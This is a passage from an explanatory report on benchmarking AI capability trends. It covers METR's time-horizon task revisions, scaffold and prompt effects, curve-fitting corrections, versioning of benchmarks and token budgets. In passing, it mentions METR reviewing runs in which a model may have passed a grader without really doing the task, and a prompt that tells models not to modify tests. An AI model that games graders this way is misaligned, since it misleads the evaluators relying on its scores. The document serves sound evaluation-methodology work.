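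The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days both for TH1 alone and for the trend that joins the two versions, but the way METR joined them may hide an effect of the revision. METR had not re-estimated the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their TH1 values and took TH1.1 horizons for later models. Those three very old models strongly affect the slope of the fitted line. If the new tasks would have lowered their horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the joined line is too flat. METR also found that a straight line fits the points slightly less well than before.

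Readers took the revision as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, said the most relevant part of the update was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster", and compared the old figure of seven months with the trend since 2024. This comparison changes both the tasks and the start date. On the old tasks, models released since 2024 already had a doubling time of 109 days, and the new tasks reduced it to 89. Most of the drop from 196 days to 89 therefore comes from starting the trend line in 2024.

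### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed its testing software in the same revision, from Vivaria to Inspect, so the shifts in the table above could come from either change. To tell them apart, METR ran three models on both suites in both programs. These are the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, and the number of doublings between the weakest model and the strongest:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
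|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 6 (3–12) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | 56 (32–90) | 57 (30–101) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) |
| Doublings, GPT-4o to o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Switching to the new tasks widens the gap between GPT-4o and o3 by about 0.9 of a doubling in either program, and switching to Inspect widens it by about 0.3 on either suite. The tasks therefore account for roughly three quarters of the increase. These figures are rough because METR rounded the horizons on the new suite to whole minutes, which could shift a 5-minute horizon by 0.15 of a doubling.

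METR also concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, and that most come from the tasks and random noise. The 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this. METR only ever ran that model in Vivaria, so Inspect cannot have caused the fall.

The intervals in the table are so wide that they would hide almost any difference between the programs. They include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is irrelevant when both programs run the same ones. METR therefore used paired t-tests, which compare each task's success rate in the two programs, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Of the five models it tested this way on the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference.

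METR also compared the results task by task. Success rates were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were significant, and METR saw no pattern in the outliers. A few broken tasks therefore probably don't explain the overall difference. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 16 minutes longer in Vivaria than in Inspect, but on the new tasks it was 3 minutes shorter.

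### The same results, analysed differently

The same list of successes and failures can yield different horizons depending on how it is analyzed. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

As METR explains, the fit should maximise loglik, the logarithm of the probability of a model's recorded results, with METR's task weights. The code instead maximised

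$$C \cdot \text{loglik} - \beta^2$$

with $C = 10$. The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularisation, and it made every curve a little too shallow.

A shallower curve raises the task length at which a strong model succeeds 50% of the time and lowers it for a weak model. Suppose most of the data are from tasks of about an hour, where the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Reducing the slope $\beta$ from 1 to 0.9 moves the strong model's 50% point from 4.6 hours to 5.4 and the weak model's from 13 minutes to 11. The gap between the two points grows from 4.4 doublings to 4.9, although neither model has solved any more tasks. If the models came out two years apart, the doubling time drops from 166 days to 150.

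METR published the horizons for TH1 and TH1.1 before it found the mistake, so both columns in the tables above contain it. Any difference between one of those figures and a horizon published after 3 March reflects the change in analysis as well as the difference between the models. At 131 days per doubling, a 20% difference equals about six weeks of progress.

Horizon estimates for the newest models are also the most sensitive to reasonable analysis choices. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. METR also found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When Fithian used curves that allow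 difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans, estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. METR computes those intervals by resampling the tasks and runs but always applies the same analysis, so they don't include uncertainty about which analysis to use.

The human times can also change. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. METR (2026) notes that an arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's figure instead. METR estimates that 80% of these figures are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three.

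In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how this uncertainty affects the trend. Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by no more than 10%. Counting failed attempts had little effect on doubling times because it raised all the horizons by similar proportions. Even if the oldest model's horizon had risen by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the gap between them would have grown by only 0.2 of a doubling.

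METR's work suggests that errors in human times could distort the trend. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high, and only the strongest models have horizons in that range. A rough correction by METR lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but did not substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The correction lengthens the doubling time between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 by 9%, from about 138 days to 151, which is consistent with ErnestScribbler's result. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

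### Freezing, matching and re-scoring

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by freezing a version before the first run. That means saving the list of items, their exact text, the computer images they run in, the graders, the weights and the analysis code, and numbering the package. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified. When it changed the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, it raised the version number to 2.0.0, reran key models and limited its default chart to results from the new version. It reports that scores rose significantly. Versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 cover later changes that it did not expect to affect scores. The SWE-bench leaderboard also uses version numbers to record small changes.

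No version of a benchmark stays usable indefinitely. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its TH1.1 tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described new models' abilities as harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

If the two models have already taken different versions, the remedy depends on what changed:

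| What changed | What to do | Needs the older model? |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Re-score the saved runs of both models | No |
| Human times, weights or analysis code | Recalculate both scores | No |
| Items removed | Remove them from both scores | No |
| Items added | Run both models on them, or leave them out | Only to include them |
| Wording or environment | Run both models again, or leave the items out | Only to include them |

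The simplest approach is to score both models on the items that did not change. OpenAI printed the names of its 23 missing problems, so a company that ran all 500 can calculate its own score on the same 477. OpenAI's 477 and Epoch AI's 484 must share at least 461 problems. For METR's two versions, the common set is the 102 unchanged tasks plus the 13 whose only change was a new human time, provided both analyses use the new times. METR has published the data for both versions, so anyone can make this comparison, even for models that developers have withdrawn. But TH1 had few long tasks, so the intervals for the best models would be wide again.

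After repairing a grader, the evaluator should re-score the old runs as well as the new ones. Otherwise, only the newer model benefits from the repair. Re-scoring takes little effort and works even if nobody can run the older model any more. But the evaluator must have kept each run's transcript and final files, because a repaired test has to run on the model's code.

Human judgement has to be kept the same too. METR flags runs in which a model may have passed the grader without doing the task, and several people review them before METR finalises the score. If reviewers learn to recognise a new trick, they need to look for it in the older models' runs too. If a grader was faulty and a model could see its output while working, re-scoring is not enough, because the model may have abandoned a correct solution that the grader rejected. Those tasks have to be run again or left out for both models.

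## Keeping the scaffold and the prompt the same

Two models can take exactly the same test and still get different amounts of help from the software around them. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes a scaffold as three procedures. $C$ selects the text the model sees, $U$ carries out the model's reply and updates the state of the task, and $T$ ends the run. At step $t$, with the task in state $s_t$,

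$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the text shown to the model, $a_t$ is its reply and $o_t$ is the result of carrying the reply out. Only $\pi$, the probability distribution over replies, belongs to the model. Rewriting $C$, $U$ or $T$ can change the score while the model stays the same.

### What each part of a scaffold can do to a score

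Scaffolds differ most visibly in their tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding scaffolds, found that Aider gives the model no tools to call and SWE-agent gives it 35. A missing tool can make a task impossible, but a long list takes up context and gives the model more chances to pick the wrong tool. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the company Vercel where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

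Context management determines how much of a model's earlier work stays in its context. mini-swe-agent sends the complete history at every step, while OpenHands condenses the older parts. A model with a small context window may need the condensed history, while a newer model with a large window may do better with the complete one.

Some scaffolds add planning or rating steps, which are extra calls to the model before it acts. A rating step can stop a bad command before it runs, and a written plan can keep the model on track during a long task. But plans can also do harm, as when METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the model once worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

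A scaffold's retry rules can affect the score as much as its planning does. If a model solves a task on 40% of attempts, and the scaffold makes two independent attempts and always picks a correct one when there is one, the success rate rises to $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. Real scaffolds sometimes pick the wrong attempt, so they gain less.

The system prompt can affect when a model plans, checks its work and stops, because it usually contains instructions on each. METR notes that Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts than its own scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

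A scaffold can also lower a score by accident. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds made agents use a different copy of Node (a program for running JavaScript) than the grader did. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the grader then crashed and recorded a failure.

Gundlach and colleagues could not separate the contributions of these parts in their data. Most published measurements likewise compare whole scaffolds.

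### Differences of up to 30 points

Epoch AI found an 11-point difference between scaffolds for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and a difference of up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It considers the scaffold the largest single influence on the score in such tests, especially for weaker models.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears there in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points, while the top thirty entries were all within 8.8 points of each other. These ranges do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Teams submitted five model–scaffold pairs more than once, and scores for the same pair typically differed by 5.4 points. Teams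 also chose their own scaffolds and put in different amounts of effort.

Starace ran the GAIA comparison as a preregistered experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each of the five models attempted the same 139 questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold was a ReAct loop. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model.

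A fault in the interface to Anthropic's models ended some attempts early, so Starace analysed the results with and without those attempts. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

| Model | Level 1, faulty attempts excluded | Level 2, faulty attempts excluded | Level 2, faulty attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
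| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true only at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points to 3. If this pattern holds elsewhere, better models will not solve the problem, because evaluators keep moving to harder tasks.

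The 28-point gap is between 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool and a text editor. This difference in tools could account for much of the gap, since in Starace's statistical model the other two scaffolds gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct. Those two scaffolds had identical tools, and on Level 2 Gemini scored 75% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% in planner-then-executor, a difference of 11 points from the structure of the scaffold alone.

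The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Gundlach and colleagues analysed, shows even larger gaps between scaffolds. It usually runs each model in a general scaffold and in one written for the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general scaffold.

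Scaffolds can change the cost even more than the score. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the switch cut the price by as much as roughly two years of progress would. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 scored nearly the same in two scaffolds, but used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

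### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They first predicted each score, converted to log-odds, from the benchmark and the price of the run. These two factors explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

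This result is about performance at a given price. Strong models often cost more, so holding the price constant probably removes some of the difference between models. The result therefore does not show that changing the scaffold usually affects a score more than changing the model does.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) left price out and found the opposite. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an extra effect for the pair. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and scaffolds for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and no statistical method can separate such a model's effect from its scaffold's. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. The shares were then 81% for models,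 14% for scaffolds and 5% for pairs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose runs had far more overlap between models and scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

These results are compatible with differences of 10 or 20 points between scaffolds. In Bulut's 35 runs, the scaffold effect has a standard deviation of 0.92 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a score of 50% to about 71%. The pair effect has a standard deviation of 0.56, enough to move 50% to about 64%. These effects account for small shares of the variance only because the models differ so much. One standard deviation of the model effect would move 50% to about 91%. Successive models in a series are usually much closer together than that, so a scaffold effect of 0.92 can be as large as the difference between them.

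*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that scaffolds explain only 0.3% of the variance, a finding that needs the same care. The study ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success and failure, run-to-run variation 65%, models 2.7%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. If task differences and run-to-run variation are left out, models account for about 80% of the remaining variance, scaffolds for 9% and interactions for 11%, close to Bulut's result. Most scores were also above 95%, so a better scaffold had little room to raise them.

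### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons in its own general scaffolds. Some critics object that these cannot match Claude Code and Codex, which many programmers credit with much of the improvement they noticed during 2025. If a product makes a model far more capable and METR tests the model without it, the measured time horizons will not include that progress.

In earlier tests, METR saw no major improvements from using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, or Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It ran a more careful test in February 2026 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, in which Claude Code and ReAct performed almost equally. Triframe was probably somewhat better than Codex, though the difference was not statistically significant.

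METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so it re-scored those runs. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. But METR describes its adaptations of both products as rough, and thinks telling the agents not to give up early could improve their results moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also have done better in Codex, though METR doubts it would have more than doubled the horizon.

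The test answers the objection for those two models on METR's tasks, but it does not contradict the large differences in the other studies. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. Gundlach and colleagues note that their results are relative to one general scaffold, in which the model performs every action by writing Python code. METR, by contrast, compared each product with a scaffold that already suited the model.

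Whether a person supervises the work also matters. A product built for people who check in on the work could make a programmer much faster without lengthening the tasks that its model can finish unattended. METR's chart would then correctly show no change, even though the programmer would be right to notice a speedup.

The test could also have missed a modest improvement. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is so wide that a 30% gain from a better scaffold would be hard to detect. At 131 days per doubling, that gain would look like 50 days of progress. If products improve by 30% each year while METR's scaffolds stay the same, a series measured with the products would have a noticeably steeper slope.

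Results from other benchmarks give some reason to repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues list a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 was switched from SWE-agent to a scaffold built by its developer, xAI. METR expects to keep making such comparisons as new models come out.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

An evaluator could trust a leaderboard's ranking, even if not its scores, if every scaffold put models in the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, is often cited for finding that rankings are stable. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents in a scaffold left out of the analysis, the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.92, where 1 means identical order. The score predictions were much worse, explaining 65% of the variance,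 compared with 90% when the analysis included agents in the same scaffold.

But Ndzomga was testing whether a benchmark can be made shorter. The study predicted each agent's results on the full benchmark from its results on a subset of the tasks, then compared the prediction with that agent's actual results. A high correlation means that the subset ranks agents as the full benchmark does, even in an unfamiliar scaffold, but not that the models would keep their order if someone ran them again in another scaffold.

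Gundlach and colleagues compared the same models in different scaffolds. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the models ranked in largely the same order across scaffolds. On GAIA, Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently pairs of models keep their order, was only 0.17. About 58% of pairs, $(1 + 0.17)/2$, therefore kept their order, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the ranking in Claude Code was negatively correlated with the ranking in the benchmark's own scaffold.

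Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard. They estimated how well one scaffold's ranking of models would agree with another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got values from 0.15 to 0.85 on the nine benchmarks. Running more tasks does little to solve this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can reach at most

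$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the interaction variance is half the model variance, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold, 0.80 with two and 0.89 with four. For the leaderboard's actual scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues calculate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

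Bulut found more stable rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut compared pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds. The order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gaps in both were small. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models from their results in every scaffold except Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. Noise may explain part of the disagreement. Most agents on Terminal-Bench attempt each task five times, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly has one attempt per task, so models of similar ability can swap places there by chance.

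Changing the scaffold can change the slope of a capability trend even if the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose three models, released at one-year intervals, have time horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes in one scaffold and 30, 90 and 270 minutes in another. The rank correlation between the two scaffolds is 1. But in the first, the time horizon doubles twice in two years, or once every 365 days, while in the second it doubles 3.2 times, or about once every 230 days. Rank correlation misses this difference because it ignores the size of the gaps between models, which determines the slope.

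Published results show that the gap between two models can depend on the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Inkling scored below GLM-5.3 in all three scaffolds, by 4.8 points in OpenCode, 5.7 in mini-swe-agent and 12.5 in Pi. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a scaffold with worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tau-bench, but the test had only 15 tasks, and the gap grew from one task to three.

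### Prompts that suit one generation

The wording of the prompt usually matters less than the rest of the scaffold, at least for recent models on simple tests. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different setup. Only some ask the model to think step by step, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

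Those differences were not statistically significant. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. The prompt may still have had a small effect, since a test of this size could easily miss a difference of 2 or 3 points. Epoch AI also warns that prompts mattered more for older models and can still matter a great deal in agent tasks.

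The effect of a prompt can also reverse between model generations. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested OpenAI models on grade-school maths problems. A simple prompt asked the model to think step by step, while an elaborate one described it as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. Compared with the simple prompt, the elaborate one raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%.

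One problem shows how the rules could help GPT-4o. A host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests do not come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again. With the elaborate prompt, it took the wording literally and got the right answer, 12 bags. Khan argues that the same rules made GPT-5 too literal.

An evaluator who used the elaborate prompt for both models would conclude that GPT-5 was 3 points worse than GPT-4o, and one who used the simple prompt for both would conclude that it was 3 points better. But the evidence is weak. Khan ran each combination once and tested GPT-4o on only 100 problems. GPT-4o's 4-point gain came from four problems, and if the prompts were equally good, four differing results would all favour the same prompt one time in eight. The GPT-5 result is firmer, because the prompts' scores differed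 by about 31 problems out of 1,317. However, Khan's model identifier for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

Freezing a prompt can cause problems whatever Khan's numbers show. People write prompts by looking at the mistakes of the models they have, so a frozen prompt corrects for the weaknesses of one generation. Later models may not need those corrections and may follow them too strictly. A prompt written for the newest models may leave out reminders that older ones relied on. OpenAI's program for running GPQA-Diamond uses one system message for its models up to GPT-4.1, none for reasoning models and a long one for two Claude models. This may be fair to each model, but the prompt changes along the series.

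A short prompt reduces the risk. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified describes the problem, the code, the available tools and the token budget, and tells the model not to change the tests. Any model would need this information, and the prompt gives no advice on how to think. Epoch AI also gives every model a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patching tool in OpenAI's format, so models from either company can use the format they know. Both formats have changed little over several generations.

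### Freezing the scaffold

Before freezing a scaffold, an evaluator should check that it works. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex before charting progress since GPT-4o. A match doesn't prove that the setup suits every model, but a large mismatch would have exposed a fault before it affected the whole series.

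The evaluator then saves the scaffold's code, the full text of every prompt and tool description, the settings and the versions of all supporting software, and gives the package a version number. The scaffold's name alone is not enough to identify what was run. Liu and colleagues found that three submissions pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold named epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. An evaluator who treated these as one scaffold could attribute a 23-point difference to the wrong cause. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives exact versions, such as mini-swe-agent 2.4.6 and OpenCode 1.18.29.

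A frozen scaffold will eventually stop working with new models because developers change the models' interfaces. The evaluator should then allow only compatibility fixes, which restore something that earlier models already had. If a change gives the new model additional help, the evaluator must give the scaffold a new version number and rerun the older models on it.

| Change | Compatibility fix? |
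|---|---|
| Translating the same tool descriptions into a new format | Yes |
| Repeating a request that failed because of a network error | Yes, if earlier models did not lose runs this way |
| Correcting the count of a new model's reasoning tokens | Yes, if it restores the intended limit |
| Telling the model how many tokens it has left | No |
| Adding a tool, a planning step or a second attempt | No |
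| Rewording an instruction that the new model misreads | No |

If a new model fails because it misreads an ambiguous instruction, its score understates its ability, but rewording the prompt for that model alone would give it help that the others did not get. The evaluator can either reword the prompt for all models, rerun them and start a new version of the benchmark, or keep the old wording and report how many failures it caused.

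Each fix goes in a log with its date, its reason and the models run before and after it. For example, Epoch AI recorded in its public log that it had corrected how it counted reasoning tokens for Google's models and added newer versions of OpenAI's tools. Neither change applied to models it had already tested. If a fix changes code that older models use, rerunning one of them on some of the tasks will show whether its results have changed.

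Freezing the scaffold makes the comparison controlled, but it cannot show whether that scaffold favours one model. To check this, the evaluator has to run both models in a second scaffold. *MedicalHarness* lists what to keep the same when switching: the tasks and their environments, the exact model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds. The second scaffold should differ substantially from the first. If the first is a plain loop, for example, the second could be a structured scaffold with a planning step. Both should have the same tools, which would avoid the difficulty in Starace's ReAct results, unless the purpose is to test the tools.

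Suppose the four scores, each on 500 tasks, are these:

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 46% |
| Newer model | 60% | 74% |
| Gain | 20 points | 28 points |

The interaction is 8 points. If the four scores were independent, its standard error would be about 4.3 points, roughly twice that of a single score, and the interaction would be barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing results task by task is more precise, because the difficulty of each task largely cancels out. Liu and colleagues did this by resampling the 500 SWE-bench problems many times and recalculating the interaction each time. In one of their nine comparisons, epam-ai-run led SWE-agent by 95 problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The interaction of 44 problems, or 8.8 points, was clearly significant. Six of the nine comparisons had significant interactions,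 and in some of them the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other.

With these scores, the evaluator should report a gain of 20 points in the frozen scaffold and add that it was 28 points in the second. Averaging the two would hide how much the result depends on the choice of scaffold. If the budget does not allow running every model in a second scaffold, the evaluator should start with the oldest and newest models still available, because models at the ends of a series have the most influence on its slope.

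## Setting a token budget that does not cut off the newer model

Even in a frozen scaffold, a token budget that is the same for both models can favour the older one. An older model often solves what it can early in a run and then repeats itself, so a low cap costs it little. A newer model may still be making progress when the cap stops it. These invented success rates, in per cent, show what can happen:

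| Token budget | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| Newer model | 38 | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| Gain | 8 | 16 | 25 | 27 |

Each column is a controlled comparison, yet the gain at 1 million tokens is less than a third of the gain at 64 million.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, ran cybersecurity tests with the security company Irregular at token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 kept improving as the budget grew, while older ones improved less. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

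### Scores at every smaller budget from one set of runs

An evaluator does not need a separate test for each column of such a table. The scaffold can record how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. Call this number $\kappa_i$ for run $i$, and let it be infinite if the run never succeeds. The success curve over $N$ runs is then

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\kappa_i \le t]$$

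where the bracket counts as 1 if run $i$ had succeeded by the time it had used $t$ tokens, and as 0 otherwise. Suppose five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 10 million.

Because all these scores come from the same runs, run-to-run luck does not explain the differences between them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this kind of comparison as the most credible way to show the effect of a budget. But the curve ends at the cap, so it cannot show gains from larger budgets. In that study, DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs on Cybench had a low cap. The model seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but those runs could not have shown a gain at high budgets.

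The method also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. METR points out that this holds only if the agent's actions depend on what has already happened in the run, not on what it expects later. A model that knows it has 10 million tokens may use the first 2 million to explore, and its curve at 1 million would then be lower than its score in a test capped at 1 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget and scoring rule, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes. An evaluator can find out by running a few tasks with the smaller cap.

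The right-hand end of a published curve may be based on fewer runs than the rest. AISI's chart for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, has a line at 10 million tokens to show where the number of runs falls. A bend in the curve beyond such a line can come from the drop in runs.

### Failures that a larger budget would have prevented

In the final score, a run cut off by its budget looks like any other failure, even if the model was close to a solution. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 two hours per task in the first test and sixteen in the second. The model solved 57 tasks in the long test that it had failed in the short one. On about 49 of them, it had already found the weakness in the short test, and often the whole attack. On one scheme, it had derived a formula that undoes the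 encryption in the short test but had no time to write the program, which takes seconds to run.

With the longer limit, Mythos 5 solved only 13% of the tasks it failed in the short test. It failed the other 386 in both tests. Failed runs also tend to be long. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks and found that the typical model's failed runs took about twice as many rounds as its successful ones. Under a high cap, many tokens therefore go to runs that still fail, which is the main argument for a low cap.

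A cap can still change which model performs best. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a shared spending limit stopped more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs. The model did worse than its rivals at low limits but could achieve the best results with enough budget.

### AISI's crossed experiment

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much capability the usual token budgets fail to show. It tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the same five benchmarks in the same ReAct scaffold. In one condition the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted every task five times in each condition, for a total of about 24,000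 runs across all models.

The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second language model ended the run if three or more in a row were equivalent.

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budget that published tests usually allow and measured the average gain from raising it to their own cap. The last column below divides that gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget so that the benchmarks can be compared.

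| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | New cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
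| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains, so some models gained far more than others. FrontierMath is the weakest evidence in the table because it has only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks.

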